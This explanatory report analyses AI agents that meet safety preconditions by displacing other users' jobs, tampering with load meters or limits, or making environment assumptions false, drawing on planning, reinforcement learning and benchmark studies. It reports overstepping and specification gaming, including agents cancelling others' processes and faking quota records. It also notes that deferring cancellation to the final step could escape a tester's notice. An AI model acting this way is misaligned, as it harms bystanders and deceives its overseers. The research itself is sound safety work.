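# Agents that change the world so their safety preconditions appear satisfied

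## Preconditions on action and the ways an agent can meet them

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal people have given it. Engineers often attach preconditions to those actions, which are conditions that must hold before the agent may take them. For example, there must be spare computing capacity before the agent starts a large job, or the load on a power line must be below a limit before it switches on a heater. Many of these conditions depend on what other people are doing at the time. A capable agent may be able to change what those people do, and so bring the condition about instead of waiting for it, though engineers tend to treat the condition as something the agent simply checks and respects.

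The behaviour has no settled name, and relevant research is spread across automated planning, reinforcement learning, traffic and network control, and recent tests of agents built on language models. A made-up example helps show how this research is connected.

### The cluster and the agent's options

Suppose a research institute runs a shared computing cluster with 100 units of capacity, and an agent needs to run a 20-unit job for one user. The administrators allow the agent to start the job only when everyone else's load is 60 units or less, so that the total stays at or below 80 and at least a fifth of the cluster stays free. The other users are currently using 75 units, 15 over the limit.

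The job would physically fit, since 75 plus 20 is 95, but it would exceed the administrators' ceiling of 80. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), the closest work to this example in the experimental literature, tested agents on tasks that needed a resource another program already held. It defines a capacity conflict as C_A + C_B > C_R, where C_A is the capacity the existing task occupies, C_B is the capacity the new task requires and C_R is the total usable capacity. If all 100 units count as usable, the cluster has no conflict. If only 80 do, it has a conflict, because 95 exceeds 80. The second reading is the sensible one, because the administrators decide what is usable.

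The agent can wait until somebody's job finishes and the load drops to 60, though this delays its own work. Some older models of shared resources gave agents few other options. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a 1996 paper on bargaining between software agents, describes a resource that at most m agents can use at once. An agent there can use the resource, wait for it at a cost of 1 per time unit, or do nothing. It can't remove another agent, so the agents have to take turns. An agent with administrator privileges on a real cluster has more options.

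The agent can ask the other users to release 15 units, or ask the administrators for an exception. It could also propose a smaller version of its own job. A 5-unit job would bring the total to exactly 80, which serves the rule's purpose but doesn't satisfy its wording, so somebody would have to approve it. The agent can also act without asking. It can cancel 15 units of other people's jobs or reschedule them for the night, alter the load reading so that the meter shows 60 while 75 units are in use, or raise the limit from 60 to 75 in the configuration file.

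| Option | Kind | Others' load at the start | Reading | Total with the new job | Effect on the other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for jobs to finish | Waiting | 60 | 60 | 80 | None |
| Ask, and get 15 units released | Agreed change | 60 | 60 | 80 | They give up what they choose to |
| Cancel 15 units of their jobs | Displacement | 60 | 60 | 80 | They lose work |
| Move 15 units to the night | Demand shifting | 60 | 60 | 80 | They get results later |
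| Alter the reading | Check tampering | 75 | 60 | 95 | They run with 5 units to spare and do not know it |
| Raise the limit to 75 | Check tampering | 75 | 75 | 95 | The same |

Displacement means meeting a precondition by removing or reducing other users' use of a shared resource. Demand shifting means moving their demand to another time or place. The check is the measurement or test the system uses to decide whether the precondition holds, and check tampering means making it pass when the precondition does not hold. Raising the limit is a form of check tampering because the test compares a reading with a limit, and an agent can corrupt either one. If the administrators raise the limit themselves, the same edit is an agreed change.

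Consent therefore does much to distinguish legitimate ways of meeting a precondition from illegitimate ones, including when other people's work is displaced. *Pod Priority and Preemption*, part of the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs on clusters, describes a scheduler that evicts lower-priority work when there is no room for a higher-priority job. This stops other people's jobs, just as the agent does when it cancels them, but under priorities that administrators can control. The documentation also warns that where not all users are trustworthy, a malicious one could submit work at the highest priority and push out everyone else's, which administrators can prevent with quotas. An agent free to set its own priority could therefore displace other users' jobs without cancelling any itself, because the scheduler would evict them.

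The line between displacement and demand shifting is also less sharp than the table suggests. In one run recorded by Xie and colleagues, an agent paused another task's processes to free processor capacity, described the pause as "less destructive", and resumed the processes later. That is demand shifting by a few minutes. Whether it does harm depends on facts the agent may not have, such as whether the paused job had a deadline. Moving 15 units of work to the night raises the same problem on a larger scale, and it can also block later work. If the night load is already 50, it becomes 65, and the next person who has a 20-unit job and follows the same rule won't be able to run it at two in the morning either.

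### What the rule is for

The administrators in the example use a load of 60 or less as a proxy for the safety of the machine and of other users' jobs. The machine needs free capacity to absorb a sudden surge in one job, and other users' jobs might slow down or crash if a new job crowded them.

When the load falls to 60 because people's jobs have finished, the rule has served both purposes. If the agent gets it to 60 by cancelling 15 units of jobs, the machine is just as safe as in the first case, with 80 units running and 20 free. But the users are worse off than if the agent had broken the rule and run its job at a load of 95 without incident. If the cancelled jobs had been running for nine hours, 135 unit-hours of computing are lost, and a reading of 60 doesn't show the loss. If the agent falsifies the reading, the rule serves neither purpose, because 95 units are running and anyone who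 looks at the meter will think the figure is 80.

So a reading of 60 can mean that the purpose is met, half met or defeated, because the rule refers only to the number at one moment, while the purpose depends on how that number came about. The administrators weren't careless to use the number as long as the agent had no way of moving the load. It was a good proxy then, because the reading could reach 60 only in the harmless way.

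Xie and colleagues give a standard for what an agent should do when it finds the condition unmet. Without explicit authorisation, the agent should first try to complete its task without affecting the existing one. If the two cannot safely coexist, it should explain the conflict and its likely impact and let the user decide. Xie and colleagues call the opposite behaviour "destructive resource preemption", which means obtaining the resources for a requested task by terminating, overwriting, evicting or degrading an existing task.

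The standard works well for a single person's laptop, but it needs an amendment on the cluster, because the agent's user has no more right to cancel a colleague's job than the agent has. The owners of the 15 units, or an administrator with authority over them, must agree. Xie and colleagues note that an agent can have the technical power to stop a process without knowing who owns it or whether anyone has authorised the disruption.

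### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Whether cancelling brings more reward than waiting depends partly on arithmetic from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. The definitions here follow Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

The agent is the learner and decision maker, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. On the cluster, this representation might include the current load, the hour and the queue of jobs. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state. A policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. One policy is "start the job if the load is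 60 or less, otherwise wait", and another is "if the load is above 60, cancel jobs until it is 60 or less, then start".

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over the future, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ is the reward on the step after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If finishing the job brings a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9, the reward counts in full if it arrives on the next step, but as 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, if it arrives four steps later. With γ at 0.99, the same delay leaves about 9.6. An agent with a lower discount factor gives less weight to delayed rewards. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following that policy.

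In their textbook, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, so a robot's sensors usually belong to the environment. By the same convention, the load meter is part of the agent's environment, as are the other users' jobs, and an action might affect it too. They also place the computation of the reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The textbook can stipulate this, but on a real cluster it depends on file permissions and may be false.

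The other convention is that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the administrators' software records only the current load, a cluster where 15 units of work have finished is in the same state as one where the agent has killed 15 units, and a rule or reward that depends only on that state cannot treat them differently.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward signal to convey what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, they should reward a program that learns chess for winning, not for taking pieces, since it might otherwise find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. The cluster's designers could follow this advice by rewarding the agent only for finished jobs and still have a problem, because the reward doesn't count other people's finished jobs.

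Agents built on language models fit this vocabulary a little loosely, because they usually work from written instructions and rewards shaped their behaviour earlier, in training. But they too have a policy, in that each command they might issue next has some probability.

### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their cases, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up and placing the block is fairly hard, so the agent collected the reward by flipping the red block over, which put the bottom face on top.

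The height of the bottom face in that story corresponds to the reading of 60 on the cluster. However, the Lego agent gamed its objective, whereas the cluster agent games a precondition for finishing the job, an objective that may itself be sound. Definitions that refer to a score do not quite cover this. For example, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. A slightly wider definition works better for preconditions, in which specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective or rule while defeating its purpose.

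Some of their experiments still resemble the cluster case. In one of the eight settings, a language model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but there are too few valid sales to meet its quota. Some models met the quota anyway, for instance by logging a colleague's sale as their own. All the frontier models tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. Giving a model a legitimate way to give up on the task reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. This result is relevant to the cluster, where the agent can always wait. However, the models are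 mostly from 2025, and the researchers made the exploits easy on purpose, so the rates are weak evidence of what a current agent would do with somebody else's jobs.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute many of these openings to designers' unconscious assumptions, especially the assumption that the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification itself. For example, a hypothetical system for optimising traffic could satisfy its users by giving them good directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, which amounts to shifting demand. Both would earn it a high reward.

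They also concede that no objective test separates a loophole from a clever solution, and some cases on the cluster are hard to classify. Suppose 15 of the 75 units belong to crashed jobs that nobody has cleaned up. Clearing them helps everyone, but if the agent is wrong and the jobs are still running, the same command, issued with the same good intentions, displaces somebody.

### Three separate questions

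The agent has an incentive to influence the load if doing so raises its expected return. One can work this out on paper for a given reward, discount factor and set of actions.

An agent that could gain from cancelling jobs may never do so, because it has not discovered the command or because training has taught it to leave other people's work alone. Another may cancel jobs out of something more like habit, without any calculation. Only observation can settle whether agents act on the incentive, and the available evidence is uneven. Xie and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such things happen in the world. There are also reports of incidents. According to ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, an AI assistant took another customer off a gym-class waiting list to do what its user had asked.

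The filter condition, an old device from automated planning, seems suited to removing an agent's incentive to satisfy a precondition itself. A filter condition must already hold, and the planner must not try to bring it about. Other designs leave the incentive in place and remove the means of acting on it. The two approaches are easy to confuse. For example, if the administrators of a cluster revoke the agent's right to cancel jobs, the agent still has as much to gain from a lighter load, and it may still be able to reduce the load by emailing the other users that the cluster is going down for maintenance at noon.

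## Why a planner treats a precondition as something to bring about

Automated planning is the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions in advance, using a description of how each action changes the world. The classic method works backwards from the goal. The program looks for an action that would achieve the goal, and if one of that action's preconditions doesn't hold yet, that precondition becomes the next goal. *Goal Regression*, a paper on the logic of this method, traces the idea back at least to Aristotle and suggests that people generally plan the same way.

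### Operators and subgoals

The best-known early program of this kind is STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes designed it for a robot that has to navigate and rearrange objects (*STRIPS*, 1970). The program's model of the world is a list of logical statements, such as "object B is at place b". An operator describes an action by its name, a precondition formula that must be true in the model before the operator applies, and the action's effects. The effects are an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements that the program can no longer rely on. Statements on neither list stay unchanged, so the program doesn't have to prove after every move that the other objects are still in place.

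STRIPS borrows its search strategy from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes chose it because they expected that trying every applicable operator from the starting point would generate far too many possible worlds. STRIPS computes the differences between the current model and the goal, then looks for an operator whose add list would reduce them. If the operator's preconditions don't hold, STRIPS puts them at the front of its list of goals and searches for a way to achieve them. In their worked example, the robot starts at place a and must get object C away from place c and object B to place k. Pushing C is relevant, but the robot must be at c to do it, so "the robot is at c" becomes a subgoal, which the walking operator achieves. The final plan is to walk to c, push C to b, where B is, and push B to k.

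### The cluster as a planning problem

The shared computing cluster example can be written in the same form with just two planning operators. Suppose the 15 units over the limit all belong to one job, owned by a colleague named Ana.

| Operator | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent's job | Others' load is 60 or less | Agent's job is finished | Nothing |
| Cancel Ana's job | Ana's job is running; the agent has administrator privileges | Others' load is 60 or less | Ana's job is running |

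In the starting model Ana's job is running and the agent has administrator privileges. The goal is that the agent's job is finished. STRIPS finds that this statement is missing from the model and that only the first operator has it on its add list. That operator's precondition is false, because the others' load is 75. The precondition therefore goes in front of the original goal, and the list of goals becomes:

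(others' load is 60 or less, agent's job is finished)

The search starts again with the first item, which only the cancellation operator adds. Both preconditions of the cancellation hold, so STRIPS applies it to the model, deleting "Ana's job is running" and adding "others' load is 60 or less", which satisfies the first item. The agent's job can now run, so the finished plan is to cancel Ana's job and then run the agent's. Many later planners search forwards from the starting state instead, but they can arrive at the same plan because cancelling leads to a state in which the agent's job can run. A shield, a component that blocks actions that would break a safety rule, would allow both steps if it checked only the load.

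Waiting doesn't appear in the table, and adding it would make little difference. In a STRIPS model nothing changes unless an operator changes it, so other people's jobs never finish by themselves. An operator for waiting would have an empty add list, so it couldn't reduce any difference. The designer could put "others' load is 60 or less" on that list, but this would assert that the load always drops, which may be false. Without that entry, cancelling is the only candidate, so the planner never weighs it against waiting.

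Ana's loss appears in the model, on the delete list, but the search does not take it into account. Nilsson and Fikes planned to choose which branch to explore next using factors such as the number of goals remaining and the number and types of statements in them. The designer could add "Ana's job is running" to the goal, and STRIPS would then correctly report that it has no plan. However, STRIPS tests the main goal only in the final model. If somebody later adds an operator for restarting jobs, the planner can cancel Ana's job, run the agent's and restart Ana's from the beginning. Her job is running at the end, as the goal requires, but she has lost nine hours of work.

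Nilsson and Fikes wanted users to be able to define new operators easily so that the program could solve more problems. This is useful, but it makes preconditions such as the load rule fragile. As long as no operator has "others' load is 60 or less" on its add list, the planner can only check whether the precondition holds. Once someone adds an operator for cancelling jobs that has this condition on its add list, the planner can try to make it true, even though the rule hasn't changed.

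### Conditions the planner must leave alone

In the 1970s Austin Tate, a planning researcher at Edinburgh, built a planner called Interplan that let designers mark conditions the program must not turn into subgoals. His planner Nonlin (1977) had a fuller set of condition types. Tate, Drabble and Dalton (1994) explain these types, and the larger set in the later planner O-Plan2, in *The Use of Condition Types to Restrict Search in an AI Planner*. They picture each method for doing a task as having a manager, who arranges some conditions personally and relies on other agents for the rest. A third group of conditions only determines whether the method suits the situation. For example, a method for building houses might apply only to buildings of up to five storeys. A planner that treated this limit as a goal might look for ways to remove the upper floors of a taller building.

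O-Plan2 has five condition types, and only "achieve" allows subgoals. Its filter condition is called "only use if", and one example is a military plan that applies only if a particular regiment is unallocated. That example is very close to the behavior this report covers, since a planner free to pursue the condition could make the regiment available by taking it off somebody else's mission.

Another type, "unsupervised", may suit the cluster even better. It covers conditions that the designer expects something outside the method to satisfy, and it affects only the order of events. In the example, a step that needs an empty data buffer has to come after whichever other action empties it. A related planning language calls the same type "wait-until". If the administrators gave the load rule this type, the agent's job would have to start after Ana's ended, whereas a filter would rule the job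 out while the load was 75.

Tate and colleagues introduced the types to save computing time and did not mention protecting bystanders as a reason. Planners of this family often have several ways to repair a fault in a plan. Currie and Tate (1990) explain in *Domain Knowledge for Planning* that these choices lead to search, which O-Plan has several mechanisms to restrict. Telling the planner not to pursue a condition removes a whole branch of possibilities.

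Collins and Pryor (1992), in *Achieving the Functionality of Filter Conditions in a Partial Order Planner*, objected to filters on technical grounds. Filters are commonly used to distinguish operators that represent different effects of the same action. For example, pressing a switch turns a lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on, so a designer might write two operators and give each a filter on the state of the lamp. Collins and Pryor concluded that filters don't do this effectively in a planner that is complete (it finds a plan whenever one exists) and correct (it finds only plans that work). They also concluded that filters are in general incompatible with the assumptions behind partial-order planning. A partial-order planner leaves the order of steps open for as long as it can. When it considers an operator, it may not have settled which steps come earlier, so there may be no definite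 situation in which to test the filter, and a step it adds later can change whether the condition holds.

They proposed using secondary preconditions instead. The switch then has one operator with two conditional effects, and a planner that needs the lamp on makes "the lamp is off" a subgoal if necessary. This restores completeness, but it does so by letting the planner pursue the condition again.

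Tate and colleagues replied in 1994 to a companion article by the same pair, *On the Misuse of Filter Conditions*, which argued that designers usually misuse filters. They agreed that adding or removing operators can invalidate the assumptions behind a filter, but said designers already knew that filters restrict the search, since that is their purpose. They also argued that filters work properly if designers keep the levels of a plan separate. O-Plan2 works from general actions down to detailed ones, and a filter may refer only to effects that enter the plan at its own level or a higher one, so much of what it tests is already settled when the planner reaches it. Tate and colleagues admitted, though, that designers often find it hard to choose the right type of condition without ruling out valid plans.

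Both sides therefore accept that a filter can exclude some plans, and whether this is a fault depends on the filter's purpose. Nobody minds if the planner turns the lamp off first, so excluding that plan is a defect. On the cluster, the filter excludes the plan "cancel Ana's job, then run the agent's", which the administrators would want excluded. The completeness objection works against filters as a general way of describing actions, but not against using one as a prohibition.

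The point about partial-order planning causes more trouble for safety. Suppose the agent also has to free some disk space, and it can either compress old log files or delete the working files of Ana's job, which kills the job. If the planner compresses the logs, the load stays at 75 and the filter blocks the agent's own job. The planner then backtracks and tries deleting Ana's files, which lowers the load enough for the filter to pass. So a filter stops the planner from making a lower load its goal, but the planner can still favour a plan because it happens to lower the load. O-Plan2's levels don't prevent this if both tasks are at the same level. Preventing it takes a stricter test, such as whether the load would have been low without the agent's actions.

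### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

In classical planning the world stands still between the agent's actions. Reactive synthesis deals with an environment that keeps moving. A synthesis tool takes a logical specification and constructs a controller that meets it. Few controllers could succeed against an arbitrarily hostile environment, so designers write down an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G for the controller, and ask the tool for a controller that satisfies

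A ⇒ G

that is, "if A, then G". An implication is true whenever its first half is false. The controller can therefore satisfy the formula by delivering G, or by making sure that A fails.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers of the second sort. GR(1) is a widely used class of specifications. Leaving aside rules that must hold at every step, these have the form

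(□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ) ⇒ (□◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ)

where □◇ means "again and again, for ever" and ∧ means "and". In their example a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells, three across and two down. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so both have to pass through the middle. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The obstacle could make this impossible by parking in the middle, so the designers assume that it keeps visiting the other two corners.

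A sensible robot waits for the obstacle to pass and then crosses. The tested tool, slugs, produced a different strategy. Once the obstacle has moved to the upper row, the robot goes to the lower left corner, which the obstacle is supposed to keep visiting, and stays there forever. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage. Either way, the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied, although the robot has stopped doing its task.

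The synthesised controller does the reverse of what STRIPS did on the cluster. It makes a condition false so that it no longer has to deliver anything, rather than making one true so that the agent may act. For example, a cluster specification might require the agent to keep finishing jobs as long as other users' load keeps dropping to 60. An agent that can repeatedly restart other people's jobs could satisfy this specification by never letting the load drop.

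The remedy that Majumdar and colleagues propose is an extra requirement on the controller, which they call non-conflictingness. Write L(f) for the set of endless runs that are possible when the controller follows strategy f, L(A) for the runs in which the environment meets its assumption, and pfx for the finite beginnings of a set of runs. The requirement is

pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A))

Whatever has happened so far, the environment must still be able to meet its assumption. The parked robot fails this test because the obstacle can never again reach the corner the robot occupies.

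Designers can't get the same result by adding another clause to the specification; they have to change the algorithm. A GR(1) formula applies to each run separately, whereas non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. A run in which the obstacle never reaches its corner is acceptable if the obstacle could have gone there. The standard algorithm doesn't distinguish between positions from which the controller can force its way to its own goal and positions from which it can keep the environment from reaching its goal. The new algorithm adds a fourth nested loop to the existing three. While the controller is waiting for the environment, this loop admits a position only if a path to the controller's goal remains open. In some problems, the controller could reach all its own goals while some of the environment's stayed unmet. When that is possible, Majumdar and colleagues add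 the environment's unmet goals to the controller's list.

They tested both algorithms on mazes of several sizes, and the standard one returned a blocking strategy every time. In the maze with 3 columns and 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to find a strategy with 64 states, while the new one took 201 seconds to find a strategy with 5,799 states. Blocking is evidently much simpler than taking turns. When they let the obstacle jump over the robot, so that blocking no longer worked, the standard algorithm also needed thousands of states (3,926).

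Unlike a filter, the requirement protects what other parties are still able to do. But it is met as long as they can do it eventually, by some route. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the obstacle might need to return to its starting corner to recharge before going on, and that their robot's strategy could prevent this. On the cluster, an agent that left Ana able to finish her job only at three in the morning, or only next month, would still meet the requirement.

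### When the planner should open the door

People usually want a planner to bring about its preconditions. If a robot treated "the door is open" as a filter condition, it would wait in the corridor until somebody else opened the door. If the STRIPS robot treated its preconditions this way, it could push only boxes it was already standing beside.

Converse and Hammond (1992), in *Preconditions and Appropriateness Conditions*, use the example of making buttered toast to distinguish the attitudes an agent can take to a condition. The cook can assume that a condition always holds, as with gravity, or keep it true through other habits, such as paying the electricity bill. The cook can check the refrigerator for butter, or remember from a recent shopping trip that there is some. If a condition turns out to be false, the cook can make it true, for example by plugging the toaster back in.

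The cluster's administrators meant the load rule as something to check first, but STRIPS treats it as something to bring about, like plugging in the unplugged toaster. Keeping the condition true by habit would be worse. Converse and Hammond suggest that if a plan's conditions often turn out to be false and the agent can control them, it should consider a standing plan to maintain them, such as keeping a kitchen stocked with butter. On the cluster, an agent following this advice might clear out other people's jobs every afternoon so that it never found the load too high.

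Their distinctions depend mostly on how easily the agent can check or fix a condition. Ease can't separate the toaster from the cluster, because cancelling a job may take a single command. The two cases differ partly in the purpose of the condition. The door has to be open so the robot can get through, and an open door serves that purpose no matter how it was opened. But cancelling Ana's job meets the load rule while defeating half its purpose, which is to protect other users' jobs.

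It also matters who pays for the way a robot satisfies a precondition. Geib (1992), in *A Reconsideration of Preconditions*, points out that breaking a door off its hinges is also a way to open it. The robot can then get through, which was the purpose of the condition, but the building's owner has to pay for a new door. Using the handle takes the robot a few seconds and usually costs nobody else anything.

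Geib also suggests that some conditions planners treat as fixed may just be preconditions that the agent considers too much effort to achieve. Effort alone doesn't explain the difference between the door and the load rule, because it includes only the burden on the agent. If it did, the difference would disappear as agents became more capable. A more convenient command for cancelling jobs makes cancellation easier for the agent but doesn't reduce Ana's loss.

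Geib would replace all preconditions with explicit intentions, including negative ones such as never causing a block to break. The intention "never cause another user's job to stop" would rule out the cancellation, provided the planner can foresee which of its actions stop jobs. For arbitrary rules, such as not crossing at a red light, Geib prefers to let the agent reason about the situation, since people ignore these rules when they believe the reasons behind them don't apply. This would work on the cluster only if the agent knew that the limit protects Ana as well as the machine, but the precondition contains only the number 60.

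Somebody has to supply this kind of information even for doors. A robot can open the door of a cold store with little effort, but if it leaves the door open while it fetches a trolley, somebody else's food spoils. In a STRIPS operator, the precondition for entering the cold store would look the same as for going through any other door.

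## When displacing others pays better than waiting

The planner in the last section cancelled Ana's job without considering whether to wait, because waiting wasn't among its useful actions. A reinforcement learner that can either displace a job or wait has to compare the two. Its choice depends on how likely capacity is to free up, how much the finished job is worth, how heavily the agent discounts later rewards, and how much displacing a job reduces its reward.

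### The value of each choice

Suppose the others' load is above 60, and on each time step there is a probability p that enough of their jobs finish to bring it down. If they do, the agent runs its job and receives a reward R. If they don't, the agent is back where it started, with the same prospects. Call the value of waiting W and the discount factor γ. After one step the agent has either R or another wait worth W, so

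W = γ(pR + (1 − p)W)

and solving for W gives

W = γpR / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Displacement costs the agent c immediately and brings the reward on the next step for certain, so it is worth γR − c. It beats waiting when

c < γR(1 − γ)(1 − p) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With R at 10 and γ at 0.95, displacing others promptly is worth 9.5, before subtracting any reward the agent loses by doing it. If p is 0.1, waiting is worth 6.55, so the agent gains by displacing others as long as that loss is less than 2.95. The table gives the thresholds for other values of p and for a more patient agent.

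| Chance per step that capacity frees up | Average wait in steps | Value of waiting, γ = 0.95 | Displacement pays if c is below, γ = 0.95 | The same, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.60 | 7.90 | 4.93 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.55 | 2.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.50 | 0 | 0 |

The cost c is the reward the agent itself loses by displacing someone. It doesn't include Ana's loss, and may be only the effort of issuing one command. When c is near zero, displacing others pays better than waiting whenever p is below 1. The administrators can raise c with a penalty, but the agent discounts the penalty by its chance of escaping it. A fine of 20 imposed on one cancellation in ten is an expected penalty of 2, which deters the agent on a quiet afternoon when p is 0.5 but not on a busy one when p is 0.1. A fixed penalty is therefore weakest when the cluster is crowded,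 which is also when other users are most likely to have work running. As p approaches zero, the threshold for c approaches 9.5, the full discounted value of the job.

If several agents share the cluster, scarcity can reinforce itself. An agent that waits for free capacity may find that a less patient agent has already taken it, which lowers p for every agent still waiting.

Waiting may also reduce the agent's reward directly, for example if the designers impose a penalty for the computing it uses while it watches the load. A penalty of k per step reduces the value of waiting by k/(1 − γ(1 − p)). At p = 0.1, a penalty of 0.2 raises the threshold from 2.95 to 4.33. Better tools can lower the computing costs of waiting. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 web tasks in which agents must monitor something and respond at the right moment, compared a plain sleep command with a simple tool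 that waits until a condition holds. The waiting tool substantially reduced costs, especially on longer tasks, and agents using it succeeded at least as often in most experimental settings.

Asking the other users for capacity also helps. If a polite message from the agent raises the chance of a free slot from 0.1 to 0.5 per step, the threshold drops from 2.95 to 0.45.

Greater impatience raises the threshold only up to a point, although the table suggests a simpler effect. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the threshold because the agent loses more by waiting. But displacement brings a penalty now and a reward one step later, and a very short-sighted agent doesn't value that reward either. At p = 0.1, the threshold peaks at about 5.2 when γ is 0.76 and declines as γ falls further. At γ = 0 the threshold is zero, so the agent has no reason to accept any penalty to clear the cluster.

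### Deadlines

Reinforcement learning for language models often omits discounting. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) attributes this to the usual reward arriving only at the end of the output. Without discounting (γ = 1) or a deadline, an agent has no incentive to displace others as long as p is above zero and waiting carries no penalty, because capacity eventually frees up. But an agent with a limited number of steps can run out of them before that happens.

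With n chances left and no discounting, waiting is worth R(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). For R = 10, p = 0.1 and ten chances, this is 6.51. Displacing is worth 10 − c, where c is its cost, so it beats waiting to the end if c is less than 3.49. With five chances left, waiting is worth 4.10 and the threshold for c rises to 5.90. On the last chance, waiting is worth 1 and the threshold is 9.

The agent can do better still by waiting nine times and displacing on the tenth, incurring the penalty c only if all nine earlier chances have failed (probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%). If c is 5, this plan is worth 8.06, compared with 6.51 for pure waiting and 5 for displacing at once. As long as displacement is sure to work and waiting carries no penalty, displacing at the last chance is always better than displacing earlier. A tester who watched only the first nine steps would therefore see an agent respecting the load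 rule, and would miss the cancellation that follows in about two runs out of five. An agent that expected some of its cancellations to fail might start earlier.

Several benchmarks now vary this kind of pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025) grades deadlines in levels, from none through several months to less than ten minutes. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) lists time limits, step budgets and unaffordable authorised options among the conditions that lead language-model agents to trade safety for finishing the task. In some of its scenarios, no plan satisfies both the user and the rules, and the right response is to refuse. These correspond to p = 0, where waiting is worth nothing. In a preliminary study, agents met fewer of their constraints when travel-planning tasks were extended beyond fifty steps or the tools were made unreliable. This is only weak evidence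 that agents make a calculation like the one above, since an agent may also lose track of its instructions in a long task.

The same ambiguity affects *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a study of trading agents. Agents with low inventory had 1.58 times the odds of sending misaligned messages. When other models judged the messages, the estimate fell to between 1.31 and 1.36, with intervals that include no effect. The agents may have misstated things to obtain stock, or they may have skipped checks because they were busy.

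There is also evidence that pressure can make models ask a human more often. *GAIN* (2026) is a benchmark of decisions in which following a norm conflicts with a goal. GPT-5 passed 31.3% of these decisions to a human when there was no pressure, and between 54% and 72% under various pressures. Human participants complied much less under pressure and broke the norm more often. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the result illustrates that agents rarely have to choose only between waiting and displacing others, because they can also ask a human.

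### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The formula above works for one small problem. Everitt and colleagues provide a more general test in *Agent Incentives* (2021), using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of a decision problem with one kind of node for decisions, another for utilities (what the agent is trying to maximise) and a third for everything else. Arrows show what influences what, and they never form a loop. For the cluster, the main line of the diagram is

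agent's action → others' load on the next step → permission to run → agent's job finished → agent's utility

A second path runs from the agent's action through the cost of displacement to the utility. An arrow runs from the other users' own plans to the load, but none runs from the action to those plans. An arrow runs from the action to Ana's results, but none leads out of them unless the designers add one.

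An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. A diagram allows this incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. Such a path runs through the others' load, so the diagram allows an incentive to control it. No such path runs through Ana's results, so the agent has no incentive to damage or protect them. Her loss is a side effect of an action the agent takes for another reason.

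*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why the path has to start at the decision. An earlier definition counted anything the agent would benefit from controlling, so a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. The cluster agent would benefit from a public holiday, but it has no incentive to declare one under the newer definition because it can't. A new tool can therefore create an incentive. An email account, for example, adds a path from the agent's action through the other users' plans.

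Their formal definition compares two expected utilities. Write D for the decision, X for the variable and U for the utility. X_d is the value X would take if the agent chose d, and U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else followed the agent's actual choice. There is a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some situation can arise in which some alternative d gives

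E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

Under this definition, an agent can have an incentive to control the load even when its best choice is to wait. Suppose p is 0.1 and displacement costs 4, which is above the threshold of 2.95. An optimal agent waits and expects 6.55. If the load fell as it would under displacement, but without the cost, the agent would expect 9.5. Because these values differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the load, and it waits only because of the cost. The path test therefore identifies what the agent could gain by influencing, but we need the numbers to calculate whether doing so is worth the cost. A path also doesn't guarantee an incentive. If p is 1, the load falls whatever the agent does, so the difference disappears even though all the arrows remain.

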